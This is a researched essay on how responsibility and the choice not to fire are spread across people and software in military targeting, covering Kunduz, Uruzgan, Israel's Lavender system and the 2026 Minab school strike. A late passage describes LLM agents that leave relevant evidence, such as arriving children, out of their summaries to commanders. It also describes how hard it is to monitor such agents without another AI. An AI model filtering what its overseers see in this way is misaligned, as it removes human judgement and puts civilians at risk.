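While the Kunduz crew were trying to understand the order to "soften" the target, the sensor operator remarked that the controller was being vague and said that they would "stay neutral". The navigator said he would "keep painting the picture" for the controller when asked. Another crew member began a remark to a colleague by saying he did not want to tell him how to do his job. They spoke like people who saw their task as supplying a service or a description and expected someone else to decide what it meant,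 although the commander on the ground was relying on them to see the target for him.

In *24/7*, Elish (2018) studied how the US Air Force divides the work of drone warfare. She did fieldwork over 14 months between 2010 and 2015, in six American locations, among officers, retired personnel, contractors, industry professionals and researchers. She prefers the term "drone operations" to "drones" because the aircraft depend on a large network of people to maintain, operate and authorise them. She argues that this division of action and control was neither obvious nor necessary, and that it grew out of decades of military ideas about command, data and networks.

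Much of the work Elish describes resembles a civilian job. Officers present it as honourable service, but they also talk about its pay, flexibility and job security. People take part in a foreign war from bases near American towns, and their work can look mundane even to their neighbours. Elish's fieldwork suggests how routine work could make people feel less responsible without anybody trying to avoid blame, but it cannot show that this happens, because she did not set out to measure how responsible drone pilots feel. An analyst who has watched a screen, written an accurate assessment and handed over to the next shift has done the job properly, but may learn only later, if at all, whether the assessment led to a killing.

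In the Uruzgan case, a civilian contractor oversaw the video analysts in Florida, and the captain ordered the strike partly on the basis of her analysis. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reports that McHale, a general investigating the deaths, asked "What company do you work for?" and was surprised to find a contractor in such an important role.

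Holder, Minor and Mair (2018) go further in *Targeting Legality*, noting that armed drones need more people than conventional aircraft and that scrutiny by analysts, lawyers and senior officials is part of the drones' appeal. In their view, the system lets its users carry out strikes that count as legal while spreading accountability among all these people. Uruzgan gives this claim some support. The sergeant knew that the rules required positive identification, and the helicopter crews were told they had it. That phrase met the requirement, although the people in the vehicles were civilians.

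Kunduz fits the argument less well. The gunship had its crew on board, so distance from the battlefield does not explain their mistake. The investigators also had no trouble assigning responsibility afterwards. They held that the ground commander and the pilot both had a duty to know what they were attacking, and that neither could excuse himself by blaming the other. Responsibility became diffuse before the attack, when each could assume that the other had better information.

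Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, uses the Uruzgan strike to challenge the assumption that better compliance with the law is the key to protecting civilians. He also objects to treating civilian deaths from a lawful attack as regrettable but acceptable. His criticism is relevant to the discipline that followed the strike. Punishing a crew for inaccurate reports may make the next crew more careful, but the analysts still have no way to reach the captain except through that crew.

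### The helicopter crews who stopped firing

One doubt in Uruzgan did stop an attack, but only after the helicopter crews had fired their first salvo. They then saw brightly coloured clothing among the people from the convoy, a strong sign that women were present, and ceased fire. The vehicles had carried more than 30 people, according to the US military's account on DVIDS, so the halt may have saved some of the survivors.

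The crews could make this decision far more easily than the analysts could make theirs, because they saw the evidence themselves, understood it at once, and controlled the weapons. They did not have to persuade a crew in Nevada, wait for a captain who could not see the clothing, or prove that everyone in the convoy was a civilian. Unlike the Kunduz crew, they gave more weight to what they saw than to the label they had received.

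In 1999, NATO also stopped attacking a Yugoslav convoy after people questioned the target, but again the first bombs had already fallen. The captain in Uruzgan did hold off a strike before any weapons were used, when the gunship was running out of fuel, but he did so because of the distance of the convoy there, not out of concern for the people in it.

Doubts probably stop strikes before the first shot more often than these cases suggest. Investigators examined the Uruzgan and Kunduz strikes because civilians had died. When an analyst questions a label and a commander drops the target, there are no deaths and usually no reason to investigate. The two investigations therefore show how doubts can fail to stop a strike, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

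## What happened when software helped to supply the targets?

In Uruzgan and Kunduz, Americans identified the target by watching it. In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, and in the first strikes on Iran in February 2026, software helped draw up target lists before anyone decided whether to attack. Israeli officers told journalists that they approved names from such a list in about 20 seconds each, under rules that already set how many civilians a strike could kill. In the Iranian city of Minab, American missiles hit a primary school that a US military database still listed as part of a naval base. Neither military has published an inquiry like the one into Kunduz, so much of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources.

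### Lavender and the Gospel

The main account of the Gaza systems is +972 Magazine's *Lavender*, which the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers and published in April 2024. The Lavender software marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, as potential targets. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and the army relied on it almost completely.

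The magazine had already reported on Habsora, or "the Gospel", which identifies buildings to bomb. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. A program called Where's Daddy? reportedly tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they returned home, often to their families.

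The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the Lavender software had chosen someone, according to the passage that Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) summarises. One officer said people were often no more than a "rubber stamp", and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target to make sure it was a man. That check would not catch the error if the software had wrongly marked a civilian man.

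At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes a name, 30 officers could do it in the same number of shifts. A staff shortage therefore does not fully explain such short checks, although 30 officers with the right training may be hard to spare. Time pressure may also play a part, since a man who has just come home may soon leave again.

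The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Both accounts could be partly true, because officers under pressure may have spent only a few seconds on the examination that the directives require. Records of how long each officer kept a file open would help settle this, but the army has not published any. The number of news organisations that carried the officers' claims adds little support, since most took them from the same article. But Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared the accounts with the Guardian, so at least one other newsroom could assess them. The experiments in which Israeli personnel trusted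 software less than they trusted human analysts do not refute the officers' claims, because no participant had blanket approval to adopt the software's list.

### Civilian deaths permitted in advance

The officers also described how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill. Nordot reports that the limit was 15 or 20 for a low-ranking member of Hamas. For a commander, the army authorised as many as 100 civilian deaths, for example in an attack that flattened an apartment block on 31 October 2023.

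A fixed limit on civilian deaths can reduce the judgement about proportionality to arithmetic. Suppose an officer has two files, each on a low-ranking fighter who is at home with 12 civilians. One fighter guards a storeroom, and the other is about to lead a rocket crew. Twelve civilian deaths would surely be excessive for killing the guard, but might not be for killing the man with the rockets. If the limit is 15, the officer can approve both strikes just by checking that 12 is less than 15.

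Whoever set the limit weighed lives against military advantage, but only for a typical low-ranking fighter and without knowing who would be in either house. The officer has the facts about each man but doesn't have to weigh them. So perhaps nobody makes the comparison that the law requires, between these 12 people and this man.

A limit need not have this effect. Under the casualty cut-offs that US forces once used, a commander still had to judge each strike below the cut-off. The Israeli military said that its procedures also require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every target, and denied that it makes these assessments by category. If the officer who approved a name spent 20 seconds confirming that the target was male, any such assessment must have happened at another point, perhaps when staff planned the strike on the house. The officers' account suggests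 that the permitted number replaced this assessment.

A limit also makes it harder to object. An officer who could otherwise turn down a strike because 12 deaths seem too many must now explain why a number that superiors have approved is wrong in this case. The officer may still be free to withhold approval, but appears to be disputing policy rather than applying the law.

The person who approves a single strike also cannot see how many civilian deaths the limit allows in total. If an army attacked 1,000 low-ranking fighters at home and an average of five civilians died each time, the average strike would be well within a limit of 15, but 5,000 civilians would be dead. The people who set the limit can notice this much more easily than an officer reviewing one strike.

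The decision to look for people at home may matter as much as the limit. An alert that a man has returned home helps the army find him, but at a time when his family is likely to be there. The duty to minimise civilian harm includes choosing when and how to attack, and someone else has made much of that choice before an officer receives the alert.

### A school beside a naval base

In Gaza, officers reportedly expected civilian deaths and had permission to cause them, whereas the Americans who approved the strike in Minab seem not to have known that any civilians were there.

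The strike took place on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, while the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school was in session. The school was next to a lawful target, a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, satellite images show the school and the base in the same compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Orenstein (2026), a retired US Army lawyer, adds in *When Intelligence Fails* that the school had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and that it had been online for years.

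The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Munitions experts found that fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, a video shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base that day, and no other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, connected the damage with an American attack when he spoke to the House of Representatives in May. But the US government had still not acknowledged responsibility in late November. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

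Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. ABC Color's later breakdown lists 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. These add up to 156, which is also Amnesty International's total.

### How the school stayed on the target list

Unnamed officials are the main source for how this happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, quotes people directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. CNN had earlier spoken to three people familiar with how commanders approved the targets. The two accounts agree on most points, but some of the same people may have spoken to both news organizations.

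The error began at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with information about potential targets and still classified the school as part of the base. Staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that classification to set the coordinates without checking it against recent images. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that the staff relied on imagery about seven years old that did not show a school. This is puzzling, because commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Perhaps the staff had a less detailed picture, or misread it because they expected to see part of the base.

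At least one analyst did notice changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool with no connection to the database that supplied the targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that people reviewed the building several times afterwards and nobody corrected the entry. Recording the evidence is about all that many analysts can do. In the earlier depot example, the washing line could get lost because the database had no field for it. In Minab there was a place to record the doubt, but the people choosing targets did not look there.

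Before the war, analysts had to update thousands of records and ran out of time. They started with mobile targets and sites that threatened US forces, and left fixed sites for last, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, which relays CNN's reporting. This order made some sense because a missile launcher can move within a week, but a building's use can also change while its coordinates stay correct.

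The databases contained warnings that some entries were years out of date and needed checking. A senior officer had to approve each addition to the strike list, and CNN's sources say senior commanders bypassed the warnings to save time. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and thought the decision had contributed directly to the attack on the school. This may be the most damaging claim about any individual's decision, but no public document supports it. Central Command declined to comment.

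The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Officials told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalise targets, and that Palantir's Maven software had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Klare explains that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built in, can list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Staff entered the school into Maven under its old classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

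### What did people expect Maven to notice?

According to the officials in the inquiry, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not make clear why. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts confirmed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise.

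Palantir's answer is persuasive about the origin of the error, since people misclassified the building and no public evidence suggests that Maven mistook a school for a base. But the company has since added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target, and someone familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. So software could apparently do part of what the staff had wrongly assumed it was already doing.

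It is also odd that some staff were waiting for a warning while commanders were bypassing warnings. Both reports could be accurate if the alerts appeared in the old databases but not in Maven. Maven users might then have assumed that no warning meant the information was current. The published accounts do not establish whether the alerts carried over to Maven.

Orenstein raises the related concern that if Maven took in the old classification without checking it, the software may have "laundered" an existing error by making it look like the result of careful analysis. A recommendation that draws on more than 150 kinds of data can seem well supported even if only one of them helps identify what the building is.

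AI can also contribute to an error at the start of a chain. In spring 2026, the US military began planning a response to an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and AI had played a part in it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

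### The review that did not take place

Central Command once had a team of ten specialists in preventing civilian harm. Before the war, cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced it to one person, although ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials in the inquiry blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning, so more staff might not have helped unless planners had consulted them.

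Such a review was not compulsory, though it had become routine. The reviewers would have mapped the civilian surroundings, estimated how many civilians were there and suggested ways to attack that were less dangerous to them. It is unclear whether they would have spotted the school, but they would have had a better chance than another reader of the target file, because their job was to look for civilians around the site rather than to confirm that it was military.

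The missing review also affected the assessment of proportionality. Anyone who thought the building was an empty military facility would have expected few or no civilian deaths, so the strike would have looked easy to justify. Orenstein points out that such a calculation is only as reliable as the checks behind it.

### Who could have objected?

Several people in the chain might have prevented the strike, but most of them lacked a fact that someone else had:

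| Person | What they could have done | What they would have had to know |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst who wrote the 2019 note | Press for a correction to the targeting database | That the note had not reached it |
| Analysts who later reviewed the site | Reclassify it | What the note said, or what a recent image showed |
| The senior officer who approved the target | Hold it back until someone had checked | That the intelligence was years old |
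| Maven users | Ask when anyone had last checked the site | That Maven might not flag old information |
| The military lawyer | Advise against a strike without a new check | How old the classification was |
| A civilian-harm specialist | Look for civilians around the site | That the site was on the list |
| The missile crew | Decline to launch | That the coordinates were those of a school |

The lawyer, the Maven users and the crew could all have done their jobs properly and still missed the error, because they relied on the same record, like the five readers of one false file in the earlier model. Orenstein makes the same point about the lawyers, whose review would not have found the mistake if they had started from the DIA's classification. The crew had the least information, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the sailors who launched the missiles knew more about the target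 than its location.

If CNN's sources are right, the senior officer, by contrast, knew or could see that the information was old, and had the authority to hold the target back. A warning that nobody had checked the site for years was enough reason to ask for a new picture, even if the officer did not know about the school.

Warnings can still be useful when many records carry them. Suppose 600 fixed sites carry a warning, and one in every hundred has become a school, a clinic or housing. Each record is then 99 percent likely to be right, which would satisfy most countries' standards of certainty, but a commander who approves all 600 should expect to hit about six civilian buildings. Ten analysts spending ten minutes on each site could review them all in ten hours. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, so a commander who dismissed the warnings as too common would have to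 show why those ten hours were not available, as well as how likely each record was to be right.

The Pentagon moved quickly because it wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a priority target. Delaying the attack on the whole base might have seriously hurt that effort, but leaving out one doubtful building would have hurt it much less. Satellite images show at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh that appears to have hit the school directly, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Planners could have gone ahead with the strikes on the compound while someone checked the remaining target.

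Someone may have had one more chance to reassess the target, if there was time between the missiles. In March, Orenstein described three missiles. After the first, the head teacher reportedly moved the children to a prayer room and phoned their parents, and the second missile hit that room. Officials later told Bloomberg that two missiles had hit the building and its grounds. If the crew launched the missiles together, probably nobody could have acted on what the first one did. The public accounts do not show whether there was time between them.

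### Was the strike a crime?

The White House has answered questions about Minab by saying that the United States does not target civilians. Lawfare notes that calling the attack a mistake has rhetorical value, and asks what the word means in law. If the mistake was sincere, the attack on children was not deliberate, but the duty to verify targets concerns what people did to avoid such a mistake.

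The outside assessments largely agree on that question. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and Amnesty reached a similar view. In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Orenstein also thinks the strike is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify, because the building was fixed and anyone could see its new use in commercial images.

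Orenstein and the UN mission disagree about whether the strike was a war crime. Orenstein considered the crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects, which under the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. Nobody in the chain appeared to have known about the school, so he thought a prosecution for this crime was unlikely to succeed. The UN mission considered a different war crime, launching indiscriminate attacks. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed this crime in Minab and in another strike the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict, and the mission's report is not binding.

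Orenstein also wrote more than three months before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings. He thought commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates' acts without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. The reported alerts fall short of that because they were about the age of the data, not about a school. But they do strengthen the case for the lesser charge he favoured, dereliction of duty under US military law. A prosecutor would need to show that an officer knew, or should have known, of a duty to check the target and at least negligently failed to check it. An officer who dismissed a reminder to check would struggle to plead ignorance of the duty.

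### The unpublished inquiry

WYSU (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon's investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. Cohen's sources say the command then restricted the material to a handful of officers, even though others who were still launching strikes could have learned from it. They also say leaders did not order the usual in-depth review by the DIA. A US official disputed this account of the delay, saying that the inquiry was meant to replace the DIA's review and that the failures went back years and needed further examination.

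The sources suggested another motive. In 2025 a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The assessment angered the White House and Hegseth, and the agency's director later lost his job. Whether or not this explains the missing review, an analyst deciding how hard to press an unwelcome finding could reasonably take the episode as a warning.

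Families of the victims have sued the United States in the Iranian courts, and the first hearing took place on 24 November 2026. Iran says it has also started proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that relays Iranian state media. ABC Color reported on 27 November that the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions.

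In a July letter to Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked what caused this strike, what formal procedures analysts have for reporting a concern about a target, and what procedures exist for reviewing the target after they do. The analyst in 2019 evidently had somewhere to write the concern down, but the public record does not show that anyone had a duty to read it.

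## Does the choice not to fire survive when software selects the target?

The people who approved the strike in Minab apparently did not know that they were attacking a school. Even if software made no such mistakes and selected only lawful targets, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey*, there would be a strong reason not to let a weapon select and attack people by itself. With such a weapon, nobody could decide to spare someone whom the law allows them to kill. They do not extend this objection to decision-support systems, which leave the final decision to a person.

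Their argument has four premises:

1. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never require them to.
2. The freedom to hold fire, even when the law would allow killing, is part of human dignity.
3. An autonomous weapon without meaningful human control removes that freedom.
4. A decision-support system leaves it in place, because a person can still say no.

Most of the legal debate is about whether autonomous weapons could ever follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do. Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that the weapons could, so their objection does not depend on them being inaccurate.

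### Soldiers who did not shoot

The argument draws on stories that the philosopher Michael Walzer collected in *Just and Unjust Wars*, about soldiers who chose not to shoot an enemy who was, for example, taking a bath or smoking a cigarette. In one story, George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, sees a half-dressed man run along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also held back because of the trousers, which made the man "visibly a fellow-creature" rather than a Fascist. None of these soldiers would have broken the rules of war by firing. Walzer thinks their refusals are nevertheless central to those rules, because they show what it means to recognise that another person has a right to life.

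Alex Leveringhaus, in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), argues that a robot lacks an important part of human agency, the ability not to shoot. It cannot take pity on the person it has been programmed to target and put down its gun. Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called this kind of killing "death by algorithm". He was also concerned that people facing a machine lose even a faint hope of appealing to a soldier's humanity. He warned that if armies set their weapons to use all the force the law allows, the weapons will kill people whom soldiers would have spared.

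Leveringhaus and Heyns both emphasise pity, whereas Shany and Shereshevsky emphasise choice itself. A soldier who spares someone on a whim, or for a reason he could never explain, has still exercised the freedom they want to protect. By emphasising choice, they hope to avoid the obvious objection that soldiers feel hatred as well as pity.

### Who may lawfully hold fire?

Lawyers do not dispute the first premise, but a soldier is subject to his own state's law as well as international law. International law leaves a state free not to attack an ammunition dump, but the state can order a gunner to fire on it. If the gunner refuses because he pities the sentries, he disobeys a lawful order and may face a court martial. Orwell, by contrast, had not been ordered to shoot the particular man in his story.

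The legal freedom to spare a lawful target therefore belongs mainly to the commander, who reads a summary of the target that contains little to prompt pity. An analyst who has watched the sentries share a meal may feel strong pity for them but cannot call off the attack.

Sparing an enemy can also lead to other people's deaths. A commander who spares a rocket crew out of pity may leave a town exposed to the crew's next salvo. The premise is only that the laws of war do not require the attack, which leaves open whether holding fire would be right.

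### Does dignity require a human decision?

Shany and Shereshevsky think that a soldier's freedom to hold fire matters to the dignity of both the soldier and the person under attack. On the soldier's dignity, they cite the philosopher Joseph Raz, who describes an autonomous person as part author of their own life. A soldier who can step outside the logic of war is more than a cog in a machine. For the person under attack, the soldier's freedom means that death is not yet certain.

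The claim about the person under attack is harder to defend. A man asleep when a bomb hits him has no time to hope for mercy, whether a pilot or a machine released it. Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that dignity also depends on what people believe in general, and that soldiers can know long before an attack that their enemy uses autonomous weapons. But soldiers under artillery fire already live with something similar, because the gunners could stop but cannot see the men in the trench, and so cannot stop for their sake.

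The legal scholar Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the idea that autonomous weapons are unacceptable because they are not human. Soldiers make targeting decisions with biased judgement, in anger and under stress. He argues that anyone who counts the lives saved by soldiers' compassion must also count the civilians killed by soldiers who showed none.

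Suppose that soldiers on a long campaign encounter 1,000 lawful targets. They spare 20 enemy fighters out of pity, but kill 60 civilians by mistake or in anger. Autonomous weapons in their place would kill those 20 fighters but only 15 civilians, so 25 fewer people would die overall. Someone who only counts lives would choose the weapons, but someone who also values soldiers' freedom to hold fire has to decide how many lives that freedom is worth.

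Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a dramatic improvement could outweigh their objection, but they do not say how large it would have to be. They claim only that the weapons must meet a higher standard than they otherwise would, and suggest that states apply that standard in the legal reviews that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

Nobody can make this comparison for real armies because, as Bo points out in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to Heller, statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. She also thinks that comparing people with machines misrepresents how armies use AI. People choose and label the data that shape the software, and the software then shapes what people decide. If a civilian dies because a contractor mislabelled a picture, a program raised the score and an officer approved the strike in a hurry,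 the death can't be attributed only to human error or only to machine error.

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, accept that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage, but argue that some of the worst killing in history was cold and systematic. They fear that autonomous weapons will encourage more of it. They use the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of how people lose their usual restraint. Authorisation makes people readier to accept violence that a legitimate authority has ordered or tolerated. Routinisation turns killing into a series of procedures, with fewer moments when anyone has to decide. Dehumanisation places victims outside the group protected by moral rules, and can also leave the killers feeling that they are not really making choices.

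They find these processes in several campaigns. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, which a US medic called "a real incentivizing of death". According to an intelligence source, analysts in the American drone programme stopped using a target's name and called the person a "selector". President Obama later said the machinery had become too easy to use and that he had imposed reforms to remind those involved that "this isn't target practice".

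People, not autonomous weapons, did the killing in all these cases. They had the choice not to fire, which Shany and Shereshevsky value, but too few of them used it. This history is a good reason to worry about how armies organise killing, but a weaker reason to think that having a person fire the weapon will preserve restraint. Renic and Schwarz recognise that the problem is not specific to one technology, and they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide. They reply that a human system often fails to show restraint, whereas an autonomous weapon is incapable of it.

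Even if the second premise is true, the law may not yet protect this freedom. Shany and Shereshevsky find no rule in the laws of war that explicitly requires human control, and think human rights law offers a firmer basis for requiring it. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, interpreted the right to life as including a life with dignity. It said that states should not develop and use autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement unless they had established that using them respects the right to life. But the committee did not answer the difficult questions it raised, and Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer states to agree on new rules.

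### A choice made before launch

Heller also argues, in a passage that Renic and Schwarz quote, that autonomous weapons "do not 'decide' at all" but carry out the targeting rules that people have programmed into them. On this view, the third premise is wrong because people still decide whether to kill, but at an earlier stage. A commander who leaves an autonomous weapon in its launcher has held fire, and so has a programmer who excludes a type of target.

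Shany and Shereshevsky deliberately exclude such choices, counting control as meaningful only if an operator can intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement. They need a reason why a late choice matters more than an early one, and Orwell's story provides it. Orwell had gone to Spain to shoot Fascists and changed his mind about one of them because of something he saw. A programmer could decide months ahead to spare every soldier who was asleep, but could not respond to the man Orwell saw that morning.

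Renic and Schwarz add that an AI weapon does not simply follow its programmers' instructions. Engineers train it on examples as well as writing rules, so perhaps nobody has chosen how it will treat an unusual case. A commander still chooses to launch it, but may not be able to predict whom it will attack.

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a machine that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument, although they see little sign that states plan to build one. Such a machine might spare anyone who was holding up his trousers, but once the enemy found out, a whole platoon could advance that way. To prevent this, engineers might have the weapon spare one in every 50 lawful targets at random. Nobody's death would then be certain in advance, and everyone could hope to be spared.

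A random number seems very unlikely to restore anyone's dignity. If it would not, the argument cannot rest only on whether the outcome is still open, although Shany and Shereshevsky put great weight on this. It must also depend on someone being able to respond to the person they are about to kill. This makes the third premise more convincing, because the random weapon lacks that ability and Orwell had it. But it makes the fourth premise harder to defend, since the person who approves a strike may know almost nothing about the target.

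### Saying no to a name on a list

Shany and Shereshevsky give two reasons for thinking that decision support preserves the choice. The first is that people probably defer to software because they think it is better at identifying lawful targets. An officer can trust the software about that and still decline to kill the man it has identified, because the decision to spare him does not depend on whether he is a fighter. Writers on automation bias often overlook this point. The second reason is an experiment in which Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily on software's advice than on human analysts', which suggests that deference is not automatic.

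Their second reason is that the formal ability to choose is what matters, however strong the pressure to approve. Soldiers have always faced pressure from superiors and comrades, and the law still holds them responsible for what they do.

But the law treats ignorance differently from pressure. A soldier who shoots a prisoner because his comrades urge him to is guilty of a crime, but the gunner who fires on the clinic without knowing what it is probably is not. If criminal responsibility shows that soldiers under pressure have agency, the fact that ignorance can excuse a killing suggests that people who do not know whom they are killing have less of it.

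An officer watching live video might see a fighter mend a child's bicycle and decide to let him live. The officers who described the Lavender system had much less information for such a decision. They could turn down a name, but if they spent 20 seconds confirming only that the target was male, they learned nothing that set him apart from thousands of others. Such an officer could refuse all names, or some at random, but could hardly spare one man because of what they saw, as Orwell did. A gunner with a grid reference may not even know that anyone is there.

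The fourth premise is therefore true if it means a formal opportunity to refuse, but often false if it means an effective one. Software is not always the cause, since artillery crews fired at people they could not see long before computers. Shany and Shereshevsky notice the difficulty when they criticise other theories of dignity. They ask how a soldier who attacks coordinates supplied by a remote command centre differs morally from the people who program and deploy an autonomous weapon, and answer that the soldier can choose not to fire. But if he knows nothing about the person at those coordinates, his choice resembles the programmer's more than Orwell's.

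Software that proposes targets to an officer may also be easy to turn into an autonomous weapon. Bo notes that the two work in much the same way until someone uses force, and that a military could modify the software to leave the officer out. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it fuses sensor data, selects targets, and decides when and what to strike.

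### When software decides what a person sees

Even an officer with plenty of time can respond only to the facts that reach the screen. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that some software will take over the most important judgements before any officer looks. She is concerned with agents built on large language models, which receive a goal in ordinary language, plan the steps, use tools such as databases and sensors, check the results, and repeat this until they calculate that they have reached the goal.

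In one of her examples, a commander says a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent might find that three cameras had picked up a little blue, matching the hostage's clothes, and give a probable answer with its reasoning. This new kind of agent can take on such a task in the middle of an operation, whereas engineers would have had to program an older system for it in advance.

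Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful, and argues that each one also takes judgement away from people:

- Initiative: the agent can send another drone, settle for the evidence it has, or ask a person for help. Its designers may set rules about when it must ask, but a language model may still have to interpret those rules.
- Interpretation: the agent works out what the commander's words mean and reconciles conflicting reports, such as drone video of four vehicles and a patrol's mention of "a small convoy".
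- Goal-directed planning: it breaks the commander's aim into smaller goals and changes their order as events unfold, so it may end up pursuing something the commander did not intend.
- Memory: it uses past observations to interpret new ones. It may therefore treat two situations differently when they look identical to the operator, who cannot easily tell whether it knows more or has made a mistake.

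Suppose an agent is searching for armoured vehicles and finds the one beside the village school. It has enough radar and video data to identify the vehicle, so it does not ask an analyst to look. The same video shows a minibus, which the agent leaves out of its summary because it has no bearing on the goal. The commander reads an accurate description of a lawful target and never learns that children have arrived.

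Davidovic considers a commander's final approval of a strike "little more than window-dressing" if an agent has chosen the evidence, even though the commander still makes the final decision. She thinks human judgement has to be part of the explanation of why the strike happened. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who receives a police file on a murder. The file includes evidence that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but the police officer has left out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers and charges an innocent person, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake.

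She also considers two other stages at which people might exercise judgement. Developers test an agent before armed forces use it, but it may then make so many choices of its own that their intentions no longer explain what it does. Supervisors could monitor it during an operation, but no human could follow so many steps at that speed. They would need a second AI system to monitor the first, and would then be judging whether the second system worked rather than whether the target was lawful.

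The comparison with the prosecutor is persuasive, but in it a human chose the evidence. Commanders have always depended on other people's selections, and human analysts also leave things out. With an agent, however, perhaps nobody has seen the missing evidence. The police officer knew about the alibi and could have spoken up, or a colleague could have. An analyst watching the school would probably have noticed the children. If an agent watches instead, one of the few people who might have objected is no longer involved.

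Davidovic's test also gives a different result when the commander refuses a strike. If the commander approves it, the agent's selection may explain most of why that vehicle was hit, but if the commander refuses out of pity for the crew, the refusal explains why the crew survived. So the commander can still have the freedom to hold fire by her standard, but can refuse only targets the agent has selected and must decide from the facts it has selected.

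Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces already use such agents for this work. She takes Lattice, a battle-management system made by the US company Anduril, as a model of what agents might do, but knows of no public evidence that an agent runs it. But the US military's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's innovation unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

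### Fifty lawful targets a day

Even if the commander sees all the relevant facts and has every chance to refuse, Shereshevsky thinks software could still erode restraint by producing more targets. Armies have never attacked every target the law allowed. Sometimes they held back for moral or practical reasons, and sometimes they could not find or strike all of them. He imagines analysts who identify 100 lawful targets in a year and software that generates 50 a day. As the practical limit disappears, he argues, armies will move closer to the maximum destruction the law permits.

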